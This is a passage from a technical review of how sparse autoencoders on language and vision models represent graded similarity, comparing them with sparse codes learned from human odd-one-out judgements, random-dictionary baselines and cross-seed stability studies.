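Latents could disappear through two known mechanisms, the first of which is interference. Adding "yellow" moves the activation along new directions, and if some of them point slightly away from an old latent, its pre-activation falls. To simulate this, Bolik and colleagues added up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions to each noun's activation and scaled the total to the activation's original length. In the Gemma models, adding directions with positive weights produced losses comparable to those from real adjectives in some early and middle layers, but the losses didn't rise with depth as they did with real adjectives. In the other models, positive and negative weights both caused large losses. Interference may contribute, but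 the simulation leaves much of the pattern unexplained.

The second explanation is absorption, in which a specific latent, such as one for yellow tools, might replace a general one for tools. The researchers consider this incomplete as well, because the Gemma SAEs lost about as many latents as the others despite using Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption. That comparison is weak because all the Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma 3 and none of the others were. A direct test would compare SAEs with and without Matryoshka training on the same model.

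The researchers also asked a language model to describe each latent and then predict from the description where the latent would be active. Predictions were slightly less accurate for lost latents than for surviving ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation within each group. This is only weak evidence that lost latents have less obvious meanings.

### Does the fault lie with the SAE?

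The adjective experiment shows that sets of active latents don't behave like lists of properties, but it is less clear whether this is a fault of the SAE. The activation at "shovel" has to help the model predict the next word, and it may contain information that is true of a bare noun but not of a noun after an adjective. If so, a faithful SAE should drop the corresponding latents when an adjective is added. Bolik and colleagues do not report how much the activations changed when they added an adjective, so there is no baseline for judging the loss of latents. They also did not ask people how different a yellow shovel is from a shovel, but assumed that the two hardly differ. That assumption seems safe for colour but less so for condition, since people may well consider a broken shovel a worse example of a shovel.

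The typicality experiment used the activations as a baseline, and they followed human typicality no better than the sets of active latents did. This comparison favours the SAE because it shows no measured loss from using it. The rankings based on activations and on active latents also correlate strongly, which is consistent with this interpretation.

The SAE could have revealed a human-like ranking that cosine similarity missed, but it didn't. For example, if the SAE ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with the ranking by the activations, and the activation ranking has a correlation of 0 with the human ranking, then the correlation between the SAE and human rankings could be anywhere from −0.71 to 0.71. Sparsity itself doesn't prevent a match, since Zheng and colleagues fitted sparse codes directly to human similarity judgements.

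Model size probably doesn't explain the weak correlations. The main model is tiny by current standards, but Bolik and colleagues found the same weak correlations in models up to 100 times as large, and Shani and colleagues found them at 70 billion parameters. BERT-large matched human typicality better than most of the much larger models, at least in its static embeddings. The largest commercial models have not been tested, because the method requires access to a model's internal vectors.

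### Latents whose values matter

Overlap ignores how strongly a latent is active, and none of these comparisons addresses this limitation. If typicality is encoded in how strongly the "bird" latent is active, a test based on overlap can't detect it.

Research on small transformers shows that such values can carry information by themselves. *Order by Scale* describes an attention-only transformer that has to keep track of the order of its inputs. It adds the inputs' vectors with different weights and encodes their order in the relative size of the weights, rather than using a separate direction for each position.

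Suppose "A then B" becomes 0.7a + 0.3b and "B then A" becomes 0.3a + 0.7b, where a and b are orthogonal directions with one latent each. Both latents are active in both cases, so the overlap between the sets of active latents is 1 and doesn't distinguish the two orders. The cosine similarity of the codes does distinguish them, since it is 0.72 because the activation values differ.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* tests SAEs on a toy model of this kind, which copies ordered pairs. In one SAE, a single latent's value had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. For 98 per cent of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in size. The researchers then scaled the strongly correlated latent up or down, which changes its strength without adding or removing any other latent. The model swapped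 49.8 per cent of all its outputs, and 77.8 per cent of those for which the latent was active. Scaling has no effect on a latent whose value is zero, so the two figures imply that the latent was active for about 64 per cent of outputs.

The intervention makes this stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because it shows that the model's output depends on the latent's value. However, the task is artificial, the latent tracks the order of two inputs rather than their similarity, and the detailed figures are for one SAE. The result shows that an SAE can learn a latent whose degree of activation is meaningful, but it doesn't establish that the SAEs for Gemma contain one for typicality.

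A direct check would be to repeat the typicality experiment with the cosine similarity between codes, which takes the latents' values into account. One reason to expect only a modest improvement is that the values and decoder directions together give the reconstruction. The better the reconstruction, the closer its similarities are to those of the original activations, which did not follow human typicality either. Larger gains would probably require giving some latents more weight than others, as Tversky did with the features of vehicles.

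## Sparse dimensions learned from human similarity judgements

Researchers can train a sparse code to predict similarity judgements rather than to reconstruct activations. Additive clustering did this for small sets of objects, and Zheng and colleagues did it for 1,854 objects. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) continued the work in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*.

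### Picking the odd one out

Zheng and colleagues showed online workers three photographs at a time, without captions, and asked them to choose the object least similar to the other two. Each choice also identifies the most similar pair. The researchers collected 1.45 million usable judgements, about 0.14 per cent of the more than one billion possible triplets. Each pair of objects appeared only about 2.5 times on average, so a model has to infer most similarities from how the two objects compare with others.

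In their model, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), the similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their lists of non-negative values, one for each dimension:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + …

A softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that people pair i with j and leave out k is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Training adjusts the values in the lists to maximize the probability of the observed choices, with an L1 penalty on those values. The model has no decoder and does not reconstruct anything.

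Here is an example with invented values:

| Object | Food | Drink | Red | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Tomato and milk have a similarity of 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and each has a similarity of 0 to the table. The probability that people pair tomato with milk is therefore e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + 1 + 1) = 0.69. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 2, and tomato and wine have a similarity of 1.25. The tomato is now the most probable odd one out, with a probability of 0.48, and the probability of pairing tomato with milk drops to 0.29.

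The similarity of tomato and milk is 1.5 in both triplets. The third object affects the model's choice only because it adds two other pairs to compare. The model therefore does not reweight features by context, which is what Tversky thought people did when they compared Austria with other countries.

### Why the dimensions stay shared

Because SPoSE has no angle term, nothing can make up for a shared dimension that goes missing.

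Suppose robin and penguin both score 1 on a "bird" dimension and share nothing else, and neither shares anything with a truck. The model predicts that people will pair the two birds 58 per cent of the time. If a "penguin" dimension absorbed the penguin's "bird" value, this would fall to 33 per cent, the same as for a robin and a truck. People would presumably pair the birds far more often than that, so absorption would make the predictions worse. Absorption carries no such penalty in an SAE, because the decoder restores the missing "bird".

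The penalty in SPoSE also shrinks any dimension that belongs to a single object to zero, because such a dimension adds nothing to the similarity between any two objects. A code with a separate unit for each object, like the one with a latent for every weekday, would therefore fail completely at this task.

The penalty does favour merging dimensions that have nearly the same values for every object, for the same reason that it favours a "red triangle" latent in an SAE. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions, and training shrank 41 of them almost to zero, leaving 49. Another 11 runs from different random starting points left between 47 and 50. On average, about 39 dimensions in one run had a counterpart in another with a correlation of at least 0.8.

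Objects had between 3 and 29 nonzero dimensions, with a median of 14. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of shared dimensions matters when two of the three objects belong to the same category, because those two usually share more dimensions with each other than with the third. If all three belong to the same category, they share most of their dimensions, and the choice depends on the values of those dimensions.

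### How well the dimensions predict choices

People do not always agree on the odd one out, which limits how accurate any model can be. To estimate this limit, Zheng and colleagues collected at least 20 answers for each of 614 new triplets. On average, the most popular answer accounted for 67.3 per cent of responses. SPoSE predicted 63.7 per cent correctly, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, or about 89 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing.

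A harder test used 48 objects from 48 different categories. The researchers retrained the model without any triplet that contained two of these objects, then measured how often people grouped each pair together. The predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.90. With no direct comparisons to train on, the model must have predicted these similarities from dimensions the objects shared with others.

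*How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on the study by Hebart and colleagues, describes further evidence that each dimension is meaningful on its own. People gave most of the dimensions consistent labels, such as "food-related" or "red". Other participants rated objects along a dimension after seeing only example photographs that scored high or low on it, and these ratings could predict how similar people would find pairs of objects. Between 6 and 11 dimensions per object were enough to achieve 95 to 99 per cent of the model's performance.

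The list of dimensions is not final, though. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a later version with 66 dimensions, based on 4.7 million judgements. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) gives labels for a set of 66 dimensions, including "long or thin", "thin or flat" and "paper-related or flat". These sound closely related, but a model with no angle term cannot count a high value on one as similar to a high value on another.

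Human similarity judgements depend on the task used to measure them. *What does perceived similarity measure?* compared eight ways of measuring similarity, including rating pairs, sorting into piles and the odd-one-out task, with 100 participants for each. The tasks fell into three types, one of which mainly captured visual features. A code that fits odd-one-out choices well may therefore fit other similarity judgements less well.

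### Typicality and sparse codes from text

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions reflect typicality, which they had not used in training. They combined several sets of human typicality ratings and correlated them with the dot product between each object and the average of its category. The median correlation over nine categories was 0.55. Weapons had the highest correlation, at 0.69, followed by vehicles, clothing, vegetables and fruit. The correlations for furniture, body parts and tools were lower and not statistically significant, and animals had a correlation of −0.14. For the active sets of SAEs, the correlations were close to zero in most categories.

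It would be easy to credit this result to training on human judgements, but a sparse code learned from text did equally well. The method behind it, Non-Negative Sparse Embedding (NNSE), minimises essentially the same loss as an L1 SAE. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions:

| Test | SPoSE, 49 dimensions | NNSE, 2,500 dimensions | NNSE, 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
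| Correlation with similarities among the 48 objects | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Median correlation with typicality | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.25 |

Part of the difference from the SAE results may therefore come from the measure. Bolik and colleagues compared an item with its category's name, while Zheng and colleagues compared it with the category's members and took values into account. Applying Zheng and colleagues' measure to SAE codes would show how much of the difference comes from the measure.

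SPoSE was much better than either NNSE code at predicting similarity judgements, but its training objective may not be the only reason. People judged photographs, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that colours and shapes play a larger role in such judgements than in text. The accuracy figures for NNSE also come from only 129 triplets, because its vocabulary lacked many of the objects.

A cleaner test compares a sparse code with the vectors it was built to reconstruct. Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018) did this with NNSE in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*. They turned word vectors with 1,000 entries into sparse codes with 200, and image vectors with 6,144 entries into sparse codes with 1,000. They compared the original vectors and the sparse codes with human ratings of word pairs from three collections. In one, SimLex-999, "coffee" is more similar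 to "tea" than to "cup". In another, MEN, related words such as "coffee" and "cup" also score highly.

The sparse codes matched the ratings about as well as the originals did, and better in several cases. Codes that combined text and images were slightly better than their originals on MEN, about equal on SimLex-999, and marginally worse on WordSim-353, the third collection.

So a sparse code can preserve graded similarity even when training rewards only reconstruction. But these codes had far fewer entries than the vectors they reconstructed, while an SAE usually has many more. With only 200 entries for a whole vocabulary, words have to share them, and few can be reserved for a single word or narrow group.

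### The same task for artificial networks

Simulated choices from a neural network can replace the human ones. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied this idea to VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They took the 4,096 values in its second-to-last layer for each image and computed the dot products between the three images in a triplet. The pair with the largest dot product counted as the most similar. They then fitted sparse codes to the network's choices and to people's, using a Bayesian successor to SPoSE:

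| | People | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,854 | 24,102, showing the same 1,854 objects |
| Choices | 4.7 million | 20 million |
| Dimensions | 68 | 70 |
| Share of variance in similarity captured | 83% | 84% |

Some of the variance in the human data is noise that no model could explain. The dimensions learned from human judgements captured 91 per cent of the rest. The VGG-16 result is more relevant to SAEs because it is measured against the network's own activations. About 70 non-negative dimensions preserved most of the similarity structure of a layer with 4,096 values.

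The two codes agreed with each other much less. The similarities from the human code correlated at 0.55 with those from the network's code, so one accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance in the other. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually over the other pairs. Raters who did not know which code a dimension came from judged most human dimensions to be about meaning, and more of the network's dimensions to be visual or mixed. Networks with other designs showed the same bias, though it was smaller in CLIP.

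Matching labels could hide these differences. One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. Mahner and colleagues used heat maps to find the parts of an image that drove a dimension, and generated new images that scored highly on it. Both methods made the dimensions look consistent, and the mismatches appeared only when the researchers compared the network's dimensions with human ones. Labelling an SAE latent only from its strongest examples could hide similar mismatches.

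Researchers can ask language models directly to pick the odd one out. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2024) collected judgements of the 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. Both models are now several generations old. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the analysis covered 4.7 million judgements and used SPoSE to derive 66 dimensions for each model and for people. Many of the models' dimensions had a clear meaning, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' representations aligned strongly with the human representation and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and places.

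This method needs only a model's answers, so researchers can use it without access to the activations, but it does not reveal whether the model uses similar dimensions internally. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors from inside Llama 3 70B to predict human odd-one-out choices. The predictions fell short of the limit set by disagreement between people, which the paper puts at about 68 per cent, and the vectors seemed to diverge from human judgements on visual dimensions.

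### How far the comparison with SAEs goes

SPoSE shows that sparse dimensions with separate meanings can carry graded similarity when the training objective asks for it. But it differs from an SAE in too many ways to show why SAEs did poorly on typicality. The main SAE in Bolik and colleagues' typicality experiment is a useful comparison:

| | SPoSE | SAE for Gemma 3 270M |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Human choices between pairs | The network's activations |
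| Entries in the code | 49 | About 16,000 |
| Active entries | Median of 14 per object, or 29% | 60 to 150 per token, or less than 1% |
| Inputs | 1,854 fixed objects | Any token in any context |

The second and third rows matter because codes need shared active entries to show graded similarity. If active entries were chosen at random, two objects with 14 SPoSE dimensions each would share 4 on average, while two tokens with 100 active latents each out of 16,000 would share 0.6. Real codes are not random, but SPoSE has a much larger baseline overlap, which training can raise or lower. Its dimensions are also much broader than most SAE latents, and they don't have to represent anything that does not affect people's choices.

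A fixed set of objects also makes the task easier. SPoSE learns a table of values and has no encoder for new photographs. Mahner and colleagues added an encoder for VGG-16 by fitting a linear map from the network's activations to the 70 dimensions. The map explained more than 75 per cent of the variance in every dimension, and more than 85 per cent in most. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used CLIP to predict the 66 human dimensions for new images, so a green apple and a red one could receive different values.

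Researchers could also reweight the latents of an existing SAE to predict odd-one-out choices, but a good fit would be hard to interpret. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that when each model can be adjusted to fit the data, predictive accuracy may no longer show whose representation is closest to the human one, even on held-out choices. It proposes simulating choices from one fitted model, refitting all the candidates to them, and testing whether the model that produced the choices predicts them best. The same check would work for reweighted SAE latents.

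## Repeated training and random baselines

Most of SPoSE's dimensions reappeared when Zheng and colleagues repeated the training. SAEs have far more latents, and these are less consistent across runs. Training starts from random values, so a different seed produces a different dictionary. If two concepts share a latent in one dictionary but not in another, a similarity score based on shared latents depends on the seed as well as the model.

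### Matching latents across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

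By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were compared. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

| Change to the SAE | Share of latents found again |
|---|---|
| More latents | Falls |
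| More active latents per token | Falls |
| Longer training | Rises |
| L1 penalty instead of TopK | Rises |

Earlier work had found more than 90 per cent agreement, but for smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty. Stability can also depend heavily on the number of active latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of latents were stable across seeds with 64 active latents, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. This is a problem for similarity scores based on overlap. In Bolik and colleagues' clustering test, the SAEs with the most active latents came closest to human categories, but their latents may also depend most on the seed.

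A latent with a convincing label may not appear in another training run. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it.

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still have few matching latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of the latents matched under Paulo and Belrose's rule. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched.

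### A circle tiled from two starting angles

Two training runs can learn different latents and still agree about similarity. Suppose each run places seven latents evenly around the weekday circle. In run A, the latents point at the seven days, and in run B, they point halfway between adjacent days. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, both arrangements have the same loss. Wednesday activates one latent at strength 1 in run A and two latents at about 0.55 each in run B.

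| Wednesday compared with Thursday | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Active-set overlap | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cosine between codes | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cosine between reconstructions | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The angle between neighbouring decoder directions is also the same in both runs, with a cosine of 0.62. How the network arranges the days of the week determines how similar the reconstructions are, and the starting angle determines how much of that similarity appears in the codes.

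Paulo and Belrose's rule might not detect this difference. Each direction in run B has a cosine of 0.90 with the nearest direction in run A, above the threshold of 0.7, although one latent responds only to Wednesday and the other responds equally to Wednesday and Thursday. On a flat circle, a ring of four or more evenly spaced latents always passes the decoder half of the test, because every direction is within 45 degrees of the nearest latent, which means a cosine of at least 0.707. Simple circles are therefore unlikely to account for many of the unmatched latents.

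With more dimensions, every latent can fail. Suppose one run learns four orthogonal latents along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and another learns these:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

These are also orthogonal to one another and span the same space, but each has a cosine of only 0.5 or −0.5 with every latent from the first run, so none of those latents would count as found again.

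Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They used a more lenient rule, counting a latent as reappearing if any latent in the other SAE had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in nearly all runs or in almost none. The latents that almost never reappeared still occupied much the same part of activation space in every run. A classifier trained to recognise them by their directions in one SAE worked about equally well on another.

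That shared region is large, however. The unstable latents filled 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones, as measured by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. So the result doesn't show that unstable latents tile low-dimensional shapes, as Bhalla and colleagues' account of instability would suggest. The clearest support for the mechanism comes from artificial data, in which SAEs recovered the right subspace in every run but divided it among different latents each time.

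Unstable latents also contribute less to reconstruction. Removing some of the stable latents damaged it much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Active-set overlap doesn't reflect this difference because it gives a latent for a word fragment the same weight as a latent for "bird".

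Latents with close neighbours deserve particular caution. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that a measure of crowding around a latent distinguished stable latents from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If crowded latents are the unstable ones, the latents whose angles show the most similarity are also the hardest to find again in another training run.

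### Relations between latents in different models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether latents are related to one another in similar ways across language models. They ran the same text through two models and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They discarded latents for punctuation and padding, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This usually left about 20 per cent of the pairs.

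They then compared the decoder directions of the paired latents in two ways. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of latents within each SAE and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) drops the low-variance directions from each set, finds the linear maps that make the two sets most correlated, and averages the resulting correlations. For a baseline, they shuffled the pairings and recomputed the scores.

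| Comparison | Measure | Matched partners | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, all remaining pairs | SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, all remaining pairs | RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, calendar latents | SVCCA | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, emotion latents | SVCCA | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, country latents | SVCCA | 0.39 | 0.17 |

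All the groups of latents except countries (p = 0.07) did better than shuffling at the usual significance level, so the relations between latents carry over to some extent from one model to another.

RSA is the more relevant measure for graded similarity, because it tests whether latents that are close together in one SAE are also close together in the other. A rank correlation of 0.195 is far above chance but still weak. SVCCA allows a linear map to stretch the space, so it would give a circle and a long, thin ellipse a perfect score even though distances between corresponding points differ greatly. The high SVCCA scores are therefore much stronger evidence that the SAEs share a layout than that they share degrees of similarity.

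These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who counted the latents that have no good partner. Lan and colleagues removed most such latents before measuring anything.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Agreement between runs would not prove that the latents are meaningful, because two runs can agree for reasons that have little to do with concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only some of their parts. They used three baselines:

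- The random decoder keeps its initial decoder directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The random encoder keeps its initial encoder directions, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The near-random decoder can learn, but every decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, of which an average of 160 were active per token. Probing means predicting a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from one or five latents.

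| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Near-random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The near-random decoder also scored close to the fully trained SAE when a language model described latents and then predicted from the descriptions where they would be active. The predictions' accuracy was 0.88 for the near-random decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

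Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, so the usual tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful latents. Their evidence supports the second claim well, but "match" is too strong. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAEs on all of them. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds per comparison, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

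Near-ties in the causal editing scores are uninformative when both scores are close to 0.5. In this test, researchers replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target and success at leaving everything else alone, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, a baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the fully trained SAE scored only 0.527. The tie at layer 12 of Gemma, at 0.72 and 0.73, is more serious because both scores are well above 0.5.

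Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the region that any latent in the near-random decoder can reach. But a latent can still move much closer to a feature without reaching it. If r is a random starting direction and f is a feature direction at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the decoder's constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The typical cosine between random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space is about 0.02. The near-random decoder can therefore learn a great deal, including angles between latents that reflect similarity, so the random decoder is the better control for a claim about angles.

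Tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, give a stronger reason for doubt. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. All four types of SAE tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. An SAE's reconstructions can thus preserve coarse similarity even when most of its latents are wrong.

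### What sparse probing can show

Sparse probing is the test closest to the everyday claim that an SAE "has a latent for birds". Kantamneni and colleagues devoted a case study to it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Korznikov and colleagues, who cite that paper among the evidence that SAEs generalise poorly, found that a single latent from a random decoder does nearly as well as one from a trained SAE. They suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will follow any given concept by chance. Training helped more when the probe could use five latents, with the best baseline 3 to 8 per cent worse. Ghosh and colleagues found that accuracy with one latent hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million training tokens, even though the latents changed considerably. Good probing accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training found a particular concept, and it gives no information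 about which other concepts are similar.

### Graded overlap from a random encoder

None of Korznikov and colleagues' tests compares the codes of two inputs, but it is easy to calculate what a random encoder would do. Suppose its directions are random and a latent is active whenever its direction has a positive dot product with the activation. For two activations at an angle of θ degrees, the expected active-set overlap is

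(180 − θ) / (180 + θ)

| Cosine between activations | Angle | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 0.87 | 30° | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.33 |

Higher thresholds make the code sparser and lower the overlaps, but for activations of equal length the ranking of pairs by overlap stays the same. An untrained encoder therefore produces graded similarity, and with enough latents its overlaps closely follow the cosine similarities between the model's activations.

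Bolik and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between active-set overlap and the cosine similarity of activations. Their result shows that the codes preserve some of the network's similarity structure. But we would expect the same correlation from a random encoder, so the result isn't evidence that the codes preserve this structure because the latents represent concepts.

### The raw activations are not a neutral standard

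So far, the similarity of the raw activations has served as the standard for judging the codes. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that superposition distorts this standard too. Suppose a network has n features whose values form the list z, and compresses them into an activation y = Az with only m entries. The dot product of two activations is then

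yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ

The matrix AᵀA contains the dot products between all feature directions, so the result includes interference between different features, just as the similarity of two reconstructions includes an angle term.

Liu and colleagues used this to compare two networks that have the same features but compress them in different random ways. If the features are independent, the correlation between the two networks' similarity scores, taken over all pairs of inputs, is roughly m/(m + n) for n features in m dimensions. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the correlation is only 0.09, even though the networks represent the same things. In their simulations, two networks that shared only some features could have a higher correlation than two with identical features, if the identical pair compressed them more.

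The distortion matters less for a single comparison. In 512 dimensions, interference between random directions typically shifts the cosine between two inputs by around 0.04. That is enough to scramble the order of pairs of inputs that share almost nothing, which are most of the pairs in the simulation. It would rarely reverse the order in the bird example, where the robin's cosines with the hawk and the penguin differed by 0.26.

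Liu and colleagues recommend comparing networks by features recovered with methods such as SAEs. In simulations, ordinary SAEs undid much of the distortion. The evidence from real vision models is less direct. One model's SAE codes usually predicted the other model's activations better than its raw activations did, but the researchers had trained the SAEs partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's code.

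Their analysis also assumes that features are independent, so that any overlap between their directions is only interference. But the overlap between weekday directions represents how similar the days are. If an SAE has one latent per day, switching from activations to codes removes both the interference from unrelated features and the closeness of Wednesday and Thursday. Anyone who prefers the codes because they are cleaner therefore needs to check whether they have lost interference, similarity or both.

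### What to report with a similarity score

If a researcher finds an overlap of 0.33 between the codes for Wednesday and Thursday, three further results would make that number much easier to interpret.

Computing the same score on SAEs trained from several seeds would show how much it depends on the run. The researcher doesn't need to match latents across SAEs, because the two inputs can be compared within each SAE and the spread of scores reported. In the circle example, run A would give 0 and run B 0.33. SAEs from one published collection may not be enough, because they can share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

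Claims about particular latents require matching, and the matching rule has to be explicit. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average highest cosine, the share of latents whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that passes Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. The share of latents counted as matched depends heavily on the rule. In Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of latents, but only 2 per cent also had cosines above 0.7.

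The second result is the score from a random dictionary with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, trained on the same data. A random encoder is the right control for overlap, and a random decoder is the right control for angles between latents. If the random encoder also gives Wednesday and Thursday an overlap of about 0.33, the score comes from the activations and not from anything the encoder learned.

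The third is the cosine between the raw activations for the same inputs, after subtracting their average. If the code orders the days as the activations do, it has preserved the model's similarity structure, including its distortions. If the code agrees with the calendar or with human ratings better than the activations do, and this improvement holds across seeds and is larger than a random dictionary's, this suggests that the SAE has made readable a similarity that was hard to see in the activations.

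## Visual concepts as features with several dimensions

Two SAEs can divide the same part of activation space among different latents, so that concepts sharing a latent in one SAE don't share one in the other. One way to avoid this is to treat that part of the space as the unit, instead of the directions within it. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build the block-sparse featurizer, a variant of the SAE, and tested it on vision models. The project comes from Goodfire, and several of its researchers also worked on Bhalla and colleagues' study, which found that ordinary SAEs dilute manifolds in Llama 3.1.

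### Blocks of latents

A block-sparse featurizer sorts its latents into blocks of equal size, for example three latents each. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds an offset, with no ReLU afterwards. Each block then has a short list of values, whose length is

‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²)

Block-wise TopK keeps all the values, positive or negative, in the K blocks with the largest norms and sets every other block to zero. The decoder adds up directions as in an ordinary SAE.

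Suppose each block has two latents and K is 2. For some activation, the encoder gives (−0.90, 0.43) for a weekday block, (0.3, 0.4) for a temperature block and (0.6, −0.6) for a colour block. Their lengths are 1, 0.5 and 0.85, so the weekday and colour blocks stay active and the temperature block becomes zero.

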